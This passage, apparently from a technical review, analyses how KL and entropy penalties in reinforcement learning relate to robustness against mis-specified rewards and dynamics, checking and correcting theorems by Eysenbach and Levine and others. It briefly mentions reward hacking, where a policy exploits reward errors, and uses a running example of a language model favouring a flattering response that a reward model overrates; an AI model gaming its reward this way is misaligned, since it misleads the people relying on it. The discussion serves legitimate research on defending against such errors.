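With continuous actions, Δ = 0 gives the length of the action range instead of the number of actions. For actions between −10 and 10, this length is 20, so the original reward is again outside the set. But the length depends on the unit. In a unit forty times as large, the length is one half and the original reward is inside the set, although the robot and its task have not changed. The KL divergence does not have this problem because it compares two probability densities at the same action, so the unit cancels.

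Eysenbach and Levine work through an example with this range. The reward includes a penalty of (a − a*)² for missing a target action a*. The adversary moves the target by a distance d and halves the weight of the penalty. They calculate that their smaller set contains the new reward if

d² + ½ log(2π) + log 20 ≤ ε/T

where T is the number of steps (and π, for once, is the number 3.14). They conclude that the policy tolerates shifts of the target that grow with the square root of ε.

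The term log 20 appears to be a mistake, because the integral over actions has already produced the other two terms. Without it, the constant on the left is about 0.92 instead of 3.91. Either way, the left side is positive even when the target does not move, so the example only works if ε is positive, which lowers the guaranteed reward. Covering a shift of 1 takes a budget of about 1.92 per step, and the guaranteed reward falls below the entropy objective by the same amount.

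### Whether more regularization means less robustness

In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine vary the entropy weight τ and conclude that a higher τ makes the policy less robust, a result they call somewhat surprising. They had reported the same in 2019. For a fixed original reward, the entropy set at a higher τ lies inside the one at a lower τ. Suppose both rewards in the example rise by 1. At τ = 1 the sum of exponentials is 0.74, so the new reward is in the set, but at τ = 2 the sum is 1.21 and the new reward is outside. This conclusion is in tension with the paper's main text, which reports that robustness appears only with fairly large entropy coefficients, though the evidence there concerns changed dynamics.

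The appendix adds that a larger robust set isn't always desirable, since the best policy against every possible reward may be to do nothing. It does not compare the floors, and those change as well:

| τ | Probability of the better action | Floor on the entropy set | Floor on the KL set | τ log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.31 | 1.62 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 2.95 | 1.56 | 1.39 |

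The last column is the smallest amount by which the entropy adversary can raise both rewards equally. As τ grows, the entropy guarantee covers a smaller set but ensures more reward on it, the reverse of the trade-off under the KL penalty. The shrinking set alone doesn't show that the policy has become less robust, because the guaranteed reward also rises.

The appendix also turns the question round. Fix one altered reward r₁, choose the original reward so that r₁ lies on the edge of the entropy set, and ask which other rewards the set contains. Now a higher τ gives a larger set, according to the caption of the figure, although two sentences in the accompanying text have the comparison backwards. The caption is right. If r₁ is on the edge, the numbers w(a) = exp((r(a) − r₁(a))/τ) add up to 1, and the condition for another reward r₂ becomes

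Σ w(a)·exp( (r₁(a) − r₂(a))/τ ) ≤ 1

This is a KL set around r₁, with w as the reference policy. For a fixed w, the set grows with τ. Brekelmans and colleagues noticed that this plot matches their plots of KL sets.

### What the reply settles

Brekelmans and colleagues recommend analysing the entropy bonus as a KL penalty with a uniform, normalized reference. To repair the entropy set, they weight each exponential by 1/k or, equivalently, replace the 1 on the right side of the condition with k. The set then contains the original reward and grows with τ. In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, the repair changes the budget for each decision from zero to log k.

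This does remove both oddities, but it doesn't show that the earlier theorem was wrong about the entropy set, or that MaxEnt RL is any safer than it seemed. The lemma behind that theorem gives a lower bound for every altered reward r′, in either set or in neither:

E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] + τ·H(π) − τ log Σ exp( (r(a) − r′(a))/τ )

The entropy set consists of the rewards for which the last term subtracts nothing, and the KL set consists of those for which it subtracts at most τ log k. Subtracting τ log k from every reward in the entropy set gives exactly the KL set and lowers the guaranteed minimum by the same amount, so each guarantee implies the other.

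Suppose the true rewards in the two-action example are 1.8 and 1.3 instead of 2 and 1. These rewards are outside the entropy set but inside the KL set. The policy earns 1.666, which is above both the KL floor of 1.620 and the bound of 1.639 for this particular reward. If both actions have a true reward of 1, the reward is outside both sets, but the bound for that particular reward still applies and equals the 1.000 that the policy earns.

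Eysenbach and Levine had come close to this point in 2019. They showed that adding a constant to every reward in the robust set, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the same policy optimal in the worst case, but they warned that the policy is not robust to all these sets at once. A policy therefore doesn't determine a robust set by itself. Anyone who claims that a policy is robust must also state a floor, and a lower floor always covers more rewards for the same policy.

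The dispute was therefore about which lower bound to report. The KL version is more useful to a designer who fears that the reward overrates some actions, because it covers the original reward and some reductions. But both versions describe the same agent, which takes the better action 73 percent of the time. The choice of robust set doesn't change what the agent earns under any true reward.

When the reference is not uniform, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty produce different policies. In the earlier example of three responses, an entropy bonus with τ = 1 would give the flattering response a probability of 0.844, compared with 0.149 under the KL penalty. The guarantees then differ because the policies themselves differ, not just because of a constant.

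### A test on the theorem's own worst case

Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward theorem on four continuous-control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. They trained MaxEnt RL using the soft actor-critic algorithm with an entropy coefficient of 1/5. They compared it with SVG-0, which also learns a random policy but has no entropy bonus, and with a version of fictitious play that used an adversarially chosen reward in every update. They trained with five random seeds and scored each policy on both the ordinary reward and the worst reward in the robust set, for which they used the formula r − log π.

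MaxEnt RL and SVG-0 both did well on the ordinary reward, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case reward. Eysenbach and Levine take this as support for their proof.

The result was close to certain in advance. The average of −log π under the policy is the policy's entropy, so the worst-case score is simply the ordinary reward plus the entropy. MaxEnt RL trains on that sum, up to the weight of the entropy term, while nothing in SVG-0's objective rewards entropy. (The scoring formula has no factor of 1/5, so it is the exact worst case for the trained objective only if the rewards have first been multiplied by 5.)

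With continuous actions, the penalty for low entropy has no upper limit. Suppose a policy draws a single action from a normal distribution at each step. If training narrows the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, the entropy falls by log 100, about 4.6. Over a thousand steps, the worst-case score drops by about 4,600 points, even if the narrower policy does the task slightly better. An algorithm that learns to act precisely will therefore fail this test whether or not its behaviour would still perform well under a realistic mistake in the reward.

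The experiment does give some evidence about training. Soft actor-critic only approximates the optimum with neural networks, so its high score indicates that the approximation worked on these tasks. Fictitious play, which optimizes directly for the worst case, failed here, as its basic version had in the earlier bandit test.

A test of protection against real reward errors would need altered rewards that don't come from the formula, such as rewards based on mistakes designers have actually made. The adversary would also have to choose its reward before seeing the policy. In the Gym experiment, the altered reward depended on the policy's own action probabilities, so each policy was tested on a different reward.

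## Other penalties, many-step problems and the reverse route

The KL identity covers a single decision, or each state separately in a many-step problem. To extend it to other penalties, and to adversaries that can trade changes in one state against changes in another, researchers describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is

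μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t, starting from 0. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives E_μ[r], the agent's discounted return times 1 − γ.

Suppose a robot works in two rooms, a workshop and a store. It starts in either room with equal probability, and at each step it chooses where to be next, including the room it is already in. The discount factor is 0.9. If it chooses the workshop with probability p wherever it is, it spends a share 0.05 + 0.9p of its discounted time in the workshop. The entry of μ for being in the workshop and staying is then p(0.05 + 0.9p). If staying in the workshop earns 1 and nothing else earns anything, this entry equals E_μ[r]. Duality needs a concave objective, and E_μ[r] is a convex quadratic in p, but it is linear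 in μ because it is one of μ's four entries.

In every problem, the return and the constraints on μ are linear in μ, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a linear program. The constraints require the total occupancy of a state to equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the occupancy that flows in from all states, including itself. The change of variables loses nothing because, as Brekelmans and colleagues explain, each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, and dividing μ(s,a) by the state's total μ(s) recovers the policy.

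### A theorem for any convex penalty

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, used this to prove a duality theorem for any convex penalty Ω(μ) that meets a mild continuity condition:

max over μ of { E_μ[r] − τ·Ω(μ) } = min over r′ of { max over μ of E_μ[r′] + τ·Ω*( (r − r′)/τ ) }

Here Ω* is the convex conjugate of Ω. The proof conjugates the penalty twice, as in the KL case, and then uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of the two players. The theorem applies because the possible occupancy measures form a compact convex set. On the right side, the adversary therefore moves first, choosing a single reward r′, and is penalized for the change. The agent then solves an ordinary problem with no penalty of its own.

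A second theorem states that the penalized policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward. Husain and colleagues call this striking, because a policy trained with a penalty turns out to maximize some ordinary reward after all. But this property alone says little, since every policy is optimal for a constant reward. Their own analysis of the worst reward has a similar consequence. If raising a reward never increases the adversary's price, there is a worst reward of the form

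r′(s,a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

where V is a function of the state and s′ is the next state. When an agent collects this reward, each −γV(s′) cancels against the V of the following step, so its expected return is the average of V over starting states, whatever it does. All policies tie, as they do in a single decision, so being optimal for r′ does not single out the penalized one.

Husain and colleagues apply the theorem to soft actor-critic by writing its entropy bonus, up to a constant, as an average KL penalty to the uniform policy. With Δ = r − r′, the adversary's price is

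τ·max over s of { E_uniform[exp(Δ(s,a)/τ)] − 1 }

The adversary's penalty depends only on the most heavily distorted state. At τ = 1, lowering every reward in one state by 1 point gives a penalty of 1.72, and doing the same in every state gives the same penalty. Lowering the rewards in every state reduces the agent's return (on the scale of E_μ[r]) by only 1, so the penalty outweighs the reduction in both cases. Limiting the adversary to perturbations with a penalty of zero or less again gives the KL set with a uniform reference.

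The theorem also covers objectives with no given reward, such as imitating an expert by minimizing the divergence from the expert's occupancy measure. The adversary then looks for a reward on which the agent can earn little but the expert earns a lot. Husain and colleagues connect the penalty Σμ(s,a)² with the squared error in Q-learning, which trains an estimate of each action's long-run value by reducing the squared mismatch between successive estimates. Their equality requires that the adversary's penalty for changing the reward never increase when it raises a reward. A squared penalty does increase, so, as they note, the theorem gives only an inequality here.

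They trained soft actor-critic on altered rewards and tested it on the true ones. They added about 5 points to every reward of −5 or less in a pendulum-balancing task, and about 3 points to every reward of 0 or less in a simulated running task. In both tasks, some entropy improved the score on the true reward, but too much made it worse. The theorem's guarantee doesn't explain this encouraging result, because the true reward was never higher than the training reward and was sometimes much lower, so it lay outside the robust set at every τ.

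### Penalizing actions or penalizing visits

A penalty on action probabilities compares π(a|s) with π0(a|s) in each state the agent visits. An occupancy penalty compares μ(s,a) with a reference occupancy μ0(s,a), so it also counts how the agent divides its time among states. If μ0 is the occupancy measure of π0, the two penalties are related by

KL(μ‖μ0) = KL(state occupancy ‖ reference state occupancy) + E_μ[ KL(π‖π0) ]

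The adversary gains a corresponding freedom because its condition is now a single sum over the whole problem, Σ μ0(s,a)·exp(Δ(s,a)/τ) ≤ 1, instead of one condition per state. It can lower every reward in one state if it raises rewards enough in another. Any perturbation that meets the per-state conditions also meets the combined one, so the occupancy penalty has a larger robust set and a lower floor.

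Suppose the robot chooses the workshop 80 percent of the time, while its reference policy picks each room equally often. It then spends 77 percent of its discounted time in the workshop instead of 50 percent. At τ = 1 the worst perturbations, log(π/π0) and log(μ/μ0), are:

| Robot is in | Robot chooses | Worst Δ, penalty on actions | Worst Δ, penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Workshop | 0.47 | 0.90 |
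| Workshop | Store | −0.92 | −0.48 |
| Store | Workshop | 0.47 | −0.31 |
| Store | Store | −0.92 | −1.69 |

When the robot is in the store and heads for the workshop, the first adversary lowers the robot's reward because it chooses this action more often than the reference does. The second adversary raises the same reward because the robot is rarely in the store. The penalty is 0.19 on actions and 0.35 on occupancy.

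Relative Entropy Policy Search (2010) uses the occupancy penalty. Researchers have since tested such penalties as a defense against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. The penalty on actions is easier to compute, because a program can read the action probabilities of π and π0 directly but must estimate how often each policy visits each state.

### Penalties of other shapes

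Brekelmans and colleagues also analyse α-divergences, a family that contains the KL divergence. For a single decision the penalty is τ times

D_α(π) = ( Σ π(a)^α·π0(a)^(1−α) − 1 ) / ( α(α − 1) )

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL(π‖π0), and as α approaches 0, it becomes KL(π0‖π). At α = 2, it equals ½(Σ π(a)²/π0(a) − 1).

One rule gives the robust set for any convex penalty. A perturbation Δ belongs to it if no policy loses more than its own penalty, that is, if E_π[Δ] ≤ τ·D_α(π) for every π. Applying the rule to a policy that always takes action a shows that the adversary can lower that action's reward by at most the penalty for always taking it. In the earlier example, where a language model's reference probabilities were 0.90 for a plain answer and 0.01 for a flattering one, the limits at τ = 1 are:

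| α | Most the adversary can take off the plain answer | Most it can take off the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 (KL) | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1,666 |

Among the penalties with α of 1 or more, a higher α gives more protection against overrated rare responses and less against overrated common ones. At α = 2 the condition for the robust set is simple, provided no Δ(a) is more than τ below the average:

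E_π0[Δ] + Var_π0(Δ)/(2τ) ≤ 0

The KL condition involves the exponential of the error, while the α = 2 condition involves only its square. If the reward model overrates the flattering answer by 3 points, the KL set contains the true reward only if the model also underrates the plain answer by at least 0.24 points. At α = 2, underrating it by about 0.09 points is enough.

The optimal policy changes too. At α = 2 it is

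π(a) = π0(a)·max(0, r(a) − ν)/τ

with ν chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. It scales the reference probabilities by a linear function of the reward instead of an exponential one, and it drops any action whose reward is below ν. Take τ = 0.1 and the earlier proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for the plain, detailed and flattering answers (the detailed answer has reference probability 0.09). The policy never gives the plain answer, and it gives the detailed one 72 percent of the time and the flattering one 28 percent. The KL penalty at the same τ leads to the flattering answer almost every time.

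The policy gives an action exactly zero probability only when α is greater than 1, and the altered rewards are then no longer all equal. In this example, the worst perturbation leaves the detailed and flattering answers at 0.93 each but the plain answer at 0.73. With a KL penalty, the adversary would always gain by raising the reward of an unused action further, because the marginal penalty on that action would keep falling. At α = 2, the marginal penalty stops falling once the action's probability reaches zero. Brekelmans and colleagues describe the resulting gap, here 0.20, with a Lagrange multiplier that is positive only for actions the policy never takes.

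Even a policy that always takes the same action can have an adversary. In their example with two actions, the rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, α = 3, τ = 0.1 and the reference is uniform. The optimal policy always takes the better action, and the adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.05 and raises the other's by 0.15.

Tsallis entropy relates to this family as ordinary entropy relates to the KL divergence. With k actions and a uniform reference, the penalty at α = 2 leads to the same policy as adding kτ times the Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σπ(a)²). The two objectives differ by a constant, which matters here for the same reason as before. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that for 0 < α ≤ 1, the adversary corresponding to an entropy bonus never lowers a reward.

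### From a set of rewards to a penalty

A designer may instead know which reward errors are plausible and want the penalty that protects against them. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in this direction. They assume that the dynamics are known and that the adversary chooses its perturbation in each state independently, from a set D of permitted Δ. The worst case for a policy is then its ordinary expected reward minus

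σ_D(π) = max over Δ in D of Σ π(a)·Δ(a)

in each state. This is the support function of D, which measures how far the set extends in the direction π. It is always convex in π, so the robust problem becomes a penalized problem.

Suppose D is the ball of all Δ whose length √(ΣΔ(a)²) is at most ρ. The most damaging Δ points in the direction of π, and the penalty is ρ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √(Σπ(a)²). The length ‖π‖ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1/√k for one that chooses evenly among k actions, so the penalty favours spreading probability across actions.

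However, if two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy always takes the better one when ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 2, it takes the better action 69 percent of the time. The adversary then lowers both rewards to 0.18, subtracting 1.82 from the better one and 0.82 from the other. The KL set never permits lowering both rewards at once.

Replacing the search for the worst reward with a formula means robust planning takes only slightly more computation than ordinary planning. Derman and colleagues also derive a learning rule for the ball, which subtracts ρπ(a)/‖π‖ from each action's estimated long-run value and needs samples only from the known dynamics. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to learning with neural networks. Both papers add a second penalty for uncertain dynamics.

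If the adversary instead has a single budget for the whole problem, the ball contains perturbations of all state-action pairs together, and the penalty is ρ times the length of μ. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) studies such sets and calls the result frequency regularization, because the penalty favours policies that spread their visits over all states and actions. In the two-room example, the length of μ is 0.66 when the robot favours the workshop and 0.50 when it chooses evenly.

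Derman and colleagues also ask which sets would produce the standard penalties. For the KL penalty they use a separate limit for each action:

Δ(a) ≤ τ·log( π(a)/π0(a) )

The worst choice is to set every Δ(a) to its limit, and the average of these limits under π is τ·KL(π‖π0). The limits depend on the policy. Derman and colleagues attribute this to standard penalties being functions of the whole policy. But the fixed KL set gives the same penalty, so the dependence must come from giving each action its own limit. If the limits were fixed numbers c(a), the penalty would be Σπ(a)c(a), which only lowers each reward by a fixed amount and gives the agent no reason to randomize. A fixed set can produce a KL penalty only if it links the actions, so that lowering one reward requires raising another.

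Derman and colleagues object that Husain and colleagues penalize occupancy measures, which leaves the connection with ordinary policy penalties unclear and rules out the usual step-by-step planning methods. The claim about policy penalties seems too strong, since the soft actor-critic result concerns an ordinary penalty on action probabilities, written in terms of the occupancy measure μ.

### One objective, several robust sets

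A support function measures only how far a set extends in a given direction, so different sets can produce the same penalty. In the three-response example at τ = 1, the optimal policy's penalty is 0.333 and its floor is 0.297. The box of separate limits, the KL set, and the set of all Δ with E_π[Δ] ≤ 0.333 all give this policy the same worst case. The last set is a half-space that contains every reward under which this policy reaches its floor. The table tests five possible errors, each written as three numbers for the plain, detailed and flattering responses, in that order. A positive number means the reward model overrates that response.

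| Error Δ | In the box | In the KL set | In the half-space | Policy's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | yes | 0.63 |
| −0.25, 0, 3 | no | yes | yes | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 2 | no | no | yes | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 3 | no | no | no | 0.18 |

The box excludes the original reward unless the policy equals its reference, because any other policy takes some action less often than the reference does, and the box requires the adversary to raise that action's reward. The half-space is exact, but the KL set is the only one of the three that a designer can write down before training has produced the policy.

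Even a fixed set of perturbations is not unique. Each policy's worst perturbation meets the KL condition with equality, so removing every perturbation that meets it with strict inequality would leave each policy's worst case unchanged.

For Tsallis entropy, the two accounts give different worst perturbations. Suppose a policy takes two actions 80 and 20 percent of the time, with an entropy coefficient of 1. Derman and colleagues' adversary raises the two rewards by 0.10 and 0.40, while the formula of Brekelmans and colleagues gives 0.04 and 0.64. Both raise the policy's average reward by 0.16, which is its entropy bonus. Brekelmans and colleagues describe their robust set as the larger of the two, but it contains Derman and colleagues' box only for the KL penalty, not for Tsallis entropy. Under increases of 0.10 and 0.40, a policy that splits 60 to 40 would gain 0.22, less than its bonus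 of 0.24, so no fixed set that guarantees every policy its penalized value can contain that reward.

A similar ambiguity affects language models. The developer's data fix how often each prompt appears, so an occupancy penalty and a penalty on responses are equal for every policy. Viewed as an occupancy penalty, it suggests a robust set in which errors on one prompt can offset errors on another. Viewed as a penalty on responses, it suggests a set in which each prompt must meet the condition separately. The floor on the average reward over all prompts holds for both sets. It also holds for a still larger set, which requires only that the average over prompts of log E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] be at most zero. If a reward model overrates every response to half of the prompts by 1 point and underrates every response to the other half by 1 point, only this largest set contains the true reward. The policy's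 average reward then equals the reward model's prediction, but its reward on the overrated half is 1 point lower than predicted. Anyone who claims that a penalized policy is robust therefore needs to state the set of rewards and whether the floor applies to each prompt or only to the average.

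## Protection against changed dynamics

The guarantees described so far mostly assume that the designer knows the dynamics and that only the rewards may be wrong. A designer who distrusts the dynamics can let the adversary choose the transition probabilities instead. The KL term then measures how far the adversary's transition probabilities are from those in the designer's model, and the agent's policy is not penalized.

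### An adversary that changes the transitions

Let p0(s′|s,a) be the designer's model and V(s′) the value of the next state. The adversary replaces p0 with another model and pays θ per unit of KL, as in multiplier preferences. By the earlier tilting argument, the worst model is proportional to p0·exp(−V/θ), and its value, including the price, is −θ log E_p0[exp(−V/θ)]. Robust planning therefore changes one term of the ordinary recursion:

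V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − γθ·log E_p0[exp(−V(s′)/θ)] }

Ordinary planning uses γ·E_p0[V(s′)] instead of the second term. When θ is large compared with the spread of values, −θ log E_p0[exp(−V/θ)] is close to E[V] − Var(V)/(2θ), so the agent gives up some average value to avoid variance.

Suppose a rover can reach a goal worth 10 by a five-step path along a cliff. At each step it has a 1 percent chance of falling, which ends the trip with nothing. A longer, safe path is worth 8 for certain. Without discounting, the cliff path is worth 9.51 on average, so an ordinary planner takes it. To the robust planner, the cliff path is worth 8.64 at θ = 5, so it takes that path too. At θ = 2 the cliff path is worth only 5.79, so the robust planner takes the safe path. At this θ, the adversary raises the chance of falling on the cliff path to 18 percent at the first step and 60 percent at the last.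 It distorts the last step more because a fall loses more value near the goal.

A KL penalty on the policy, by contrast, leaves the estimated value of the cliff path at 9.51. With τ = 2 and a reference that picks each path equally often, the penalized policy takes the cliff path 68 percent of the time. If the real chance of falling is 10 percent per step, the ordinary policy, which always takes the cliff path, earns 5.90, the penalized policy earns 6.58, and the robust planner with θ = 2 earns 8. The penalized policy does better than the ordinary one only because it sometimes takes the other path by chance. It would randomize in the same way if the cliff path were certain to return 9.51.

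However, the KL adversary cannot create a transition that p0 rules out, because the divergence would be infinite. It can only raise the probability of transitions that are already possible. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this fact to prove a lower bound for robust learning with a hard limit on KL. In its examples, the agent moves from a starting state to a good state or a bad one and stays there for good. With a limit of 0.5, the adversary can raise a 10 percent chance of the bad state to 49.5 percent, but it cannot make the agent leave either state.

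If the designer's model of the cliff path gave a fall zero probability, no value of θ would make the rover cautious. Similarly, when a language model writes a response token by token, each new state is the old text plus the chosen token, so a KL adversary has nothing to distort until a user or a tool replies.

### Risk aversion and its game form

Control theorists first reached this formula by studying risk. An agent that trusts its model but dislikes risk can maximize exponential utility, the average of −exp(−return/θ). *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) traces this criterion for decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972. In 1973 David Jacobson related exponential criteria for linear systems to deterministic games against an opponent. Later work derived such games from the duality between relative entropy and the logarithm of an average exponential.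 This argument works in discrete and continuous time, even when the controller observes the state only partially.

In 2000 Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis used the duality for robust control with a hard limit on relative entropy. The limit's Lagrange multiplier serves as θ, so a designer can solve the robust problem with the methods of risk-sensitive control. Hansen and Sargent brought the idea to economics. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, proves that robust control with a KL penalty and risk-sensitive preferences give the same value in each state. (Its θ is negative and equals −1/θ in the notation used here.)

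Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, shows the equivalence for problems with a finite number of steps. His agent minimizes the average of exp(c × total cost), where c > 0 measures its aversion to risk. This leads to the same action in every state as minimizing the worst-case expected cost against an adversary that distorts the transitions and is penalized by θ = 1/c times the KL divergence of each distortion. His printed formulas use c instead of 1/c, but that cannot be right. A very risk-averse agent cares almost solely about the worst outcome, and the adversary can bring that outcome about only if the penalty for distortion is close to zero.

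The proof works backwards from the last step, calculating the exponential utility of the whole return one step at a time. This works because the exponential of a sum is a product. On the cliff path, applying the formula once to the total outcome (a 95.1 percent chance of 10, otherwise nothing) gives 5.79, the same value as working through the five steps separately.

Exponential utility of the discounted return corresponds to an adversary whose objective discounts the rewards but not the penalty for distorting transitions. Distorting a distant transition then incurs the same penalty as distorting the next one but reduces the discounted return less, so the adversary barely changes distant transitions. The recursion above discounts the penalty along with the rewards, so the agent's caution does not fade over time.

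Osogami also treats a hard limit, under which the adversary may multiply each transition probability by at most 1/α, with α below 1. The worst case in each state is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise a 1 percent chance to 10 percent, and it gives the best 90 percent of outcomes zero probability. Osogami considers this limit inflexible, because a small α discards the good outcomes while an α near 1 permits only small changes. The KL adversary avoids the first problem because it makes good outcomes less likely but never impossible.

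### Control as inference and optimism about luck

The same formula with the opposite sign describes an agent that overestimates how often chance events will go in its favor. Control as inference, which Levine reviewed in a 2018 tutorial, treats choosing actions as a conditional probability problem. It adds an imaginary event to each step, "this step was optimal", with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). The agent then infers which actions it would probably have taken, given that every step was optimal.

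If the environment is random, this condition changes beliefs about transitions as well as actions. The conditional transition probabilities are proportional to p0·exp(V/τ), and the value of a random next state becomes

τ·log E_p0[exp(V(s′)/τ)]

An agent that plans with this value acts as if the dynamics will favour it. Suppose the rover has a third option, a long shot that pays 20 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. With τ = 2 and θ = 2, the three ways of valuing a random outcome give:

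| Value assigned by | Cliff path | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on optimality | 9.90 | 10.80 |
| Ordinary average | 9.51 | 0.20 |
| KL adversary | 5.79 | 0.02 |

Conditioning on an "optimal" outcome raises the long shot's probability of success from 1 percent to more than 99 percent. The optimistic agent therefore prefers the long shot, which earns 0.20 on average, to the safe path, which always earns 8.

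The usual remedy is to keep the transition probabilities fixed at p0 and infer only the policy. This gives the ordinary KL-penalized or entropy objective, which uses the average in the middle row. If the dynamics are deterministic, all three rows are the same and no remedy is needed.

In some problems the optimistic formula is correct. In KL control, the agent chooses the transition probabilities itself and is penalized for moving them away from the environment's passive behaviour, so it brings about the favourable transitions itself. In *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities*, Theodorou and Todorov use a single duality to connect this kind of control with older work on risk sensitivity. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) also points to a duality between KL- or entropy-regularized objectives and exponential risk measures. But a shared duality does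 not make a regularized agent cautious about its environment, because the sign in the duality depends on whether the agent or an adversary chooses the distribution, and a policy penalty lets the agent choose.

### Eysenbach and Levine's dynamics theorem

MaxEnt RL thus averages over next states in the ordinary way, with neither optimism nor caution. Yet researchers had often found that its policies coped well with changed environments, and Eysenbach and Levine set out to prove that they should. Their theorem assumes that episodes last T steps, that τ = 1, and that every reward is positive. To be robust for a reward r, the agent trains on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

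r̄(s,a) = (1/T)·log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

The last term is the entropy of the next state under the training dynamics p0. The robust set contains the dynamics p that satisfy

E[ Σ log Σ p0(s′|s,a)/p(s′|s,a) ] ≤ ε

The outer sum runs over the steps of an episode and the inner one over all actions and next states. The average is over the states that the policy visits under p0. For every p in this set, the theorem claims that the return under p, including the entropy bonus, is at least

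exp( log T + E[ Σ ( r̄ + H(π) ) ] )

The proof begins by writing the return under p as an average over trajectories from p0, each weighted by its relative probability. Moving the logarithm inside the average, and then inside the sum of rewards, can only lower the result. By Jensen's inequality,

log(return under p) ≥ log T + E[ (1/T)·Σ log r ] − E[ Σ KL(p0‖p) ]

This bound holds for any policy and doesn't mention the policy's entropy. Entropy comes in at the next stage, where Eysenbach and Levine replace the KL divergence with the measure that defines their robust set. In each state the two are related by

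E_π[ KL(p0‖p) ] ≤ log Σ p0/p − H(π) − H(s′|s,a)

with the last entropy averaged over the policy's actions. The sum counts distortions of every action, including those the policy rarely takes. Against a policy that always takes the same action, the adversary can spend its whole budget on that action. A more random policy forces it to spread the budget. This captures the intuition that an agent with several ways of doing a task is harder to stop.

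The bound is weak over long episodes because the divergences add up in the exponent. Suppose the next state is a number with normal noise, and the adversary shifts it at each step by about a third of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is then 0.05 per step, or 5 over 100 steps. With a total of 5, the bound guarantees less than 1 percent of the return it would guarantee with no change.

The entropy term in r̄ also rewards the agent for visiting states with random dynamics, whereas risk-sensitive control discourages this. Eysenbach and Levine argue that an adversary should find the resulting policy harder to exploit. But the KL adversary of Hansen and Sargent has more power where transitions are more random, and none where they are certain. One difference is that Hansen and Sargent measure KL(p‖p0), while the proof here uses KL(p0‖p). Robustness to changed dynamics can therefore mean seeking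 noise or avoiding it, depending on the set of changes.

Eysenbach and Levine stress that MaxEnt RL is not robust for the reward it trains on. When it trains on an ordinary reward R, the theorem applies to the return under a different reward, exp(T·(R − H(s′|s,a))). With 100 steps and equally random transitions, increasing R by 0.1 multiplies that reward by about 22,000. A guarantee about the total of that reward therefore implies little about the total of R.

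### Whether the training dynamics are in the set

A robust set should contain the dynamics the agent trained on. If p = p0, every ratio in the condition equals 1. With k actions and n possible next states, the inner sum is then kn, and the expression equals T·log(kn). The set therefore contains the training dynamics only if ε is at least T·log(kn).

Eysenbach and Levine prove a lemma that the budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, to show that the robust set is not trivially small. But the entropy of a choice among k actions is at most log k, so this lower bound is at most T·log k, which is too small to cover the training dynamics whenever there is more than one possible next state. With 4 actions, 25 states and 10 steps, the training dynamics need a budget of 46.1, and the lower bound is at most 13.9.

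The lemma also gives an exact expression for ε, which adds a term for the randomness of the worst-case dynamics. According to the formulas in its proof, the worst dynamics make every next state equally likely, so ε = T·(log n + H(π)). Even this value is too small unless the policy picks every action equally often.

The problem comes from a step in the appendix. The proof needs at least one model strictly inside the set, and Eysenbach and Levine use the unaltered dynamics, which they claim meet this condition for any positive ε. That would be true if their measure, like a KL divergence, were zero for two identical models.

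The proof has a second gap, which can make the guaranteed return too high. In a problem with one step, one action, two equally likely next states and a reward of 1, the agent always earns 1. The pessimistic reward is log 1 + log 2, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 2 on the return. The exact expression for ε gives log 2, and the set then contains only the training dynamics. As in the reward theorem, the proof does not account for the fact that a budget of ε lowers the worst case. Multiplying the bound by exp(−ε) corrects this and makes the guarantee in the example exactly 1.

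Part of the theorem still holds after the correction. For a fixed ε, the factor exp(−ε) is the same for all policies, so training on r̄ with an entropy bonus still maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return. But the bound can be extremely low. In the example with 4 actions and 25 states, a budget large enough to include the training dynamics multiplies the guarantee by 10⁻²⁰. The entropy terms offset this when the policy and the environment are both very random, but hardly at all when both are nearly deterministic.

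With continuous states the measure behaves even more strangely. In a worked example, states and actions lie between −10 and 10, and the next state has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the next state by β. According to Eysenbach and Levine, this requires a budget per step of

½β² + log(8√π) + log 20

which is 5.65 when β = 0. (The constant contains an arithmetic slip, and the correct figure is about 4.61.) The training dynamics require log 400, or 5.99, so the measure treats a noisier environment as closer to the original than the original is to itself. Eysenbach and Levine themselves note that the penalty would be infinite if the adversary kept the original noise level. On an unbounded state space, that rules out the training dynamics at any finite budget.

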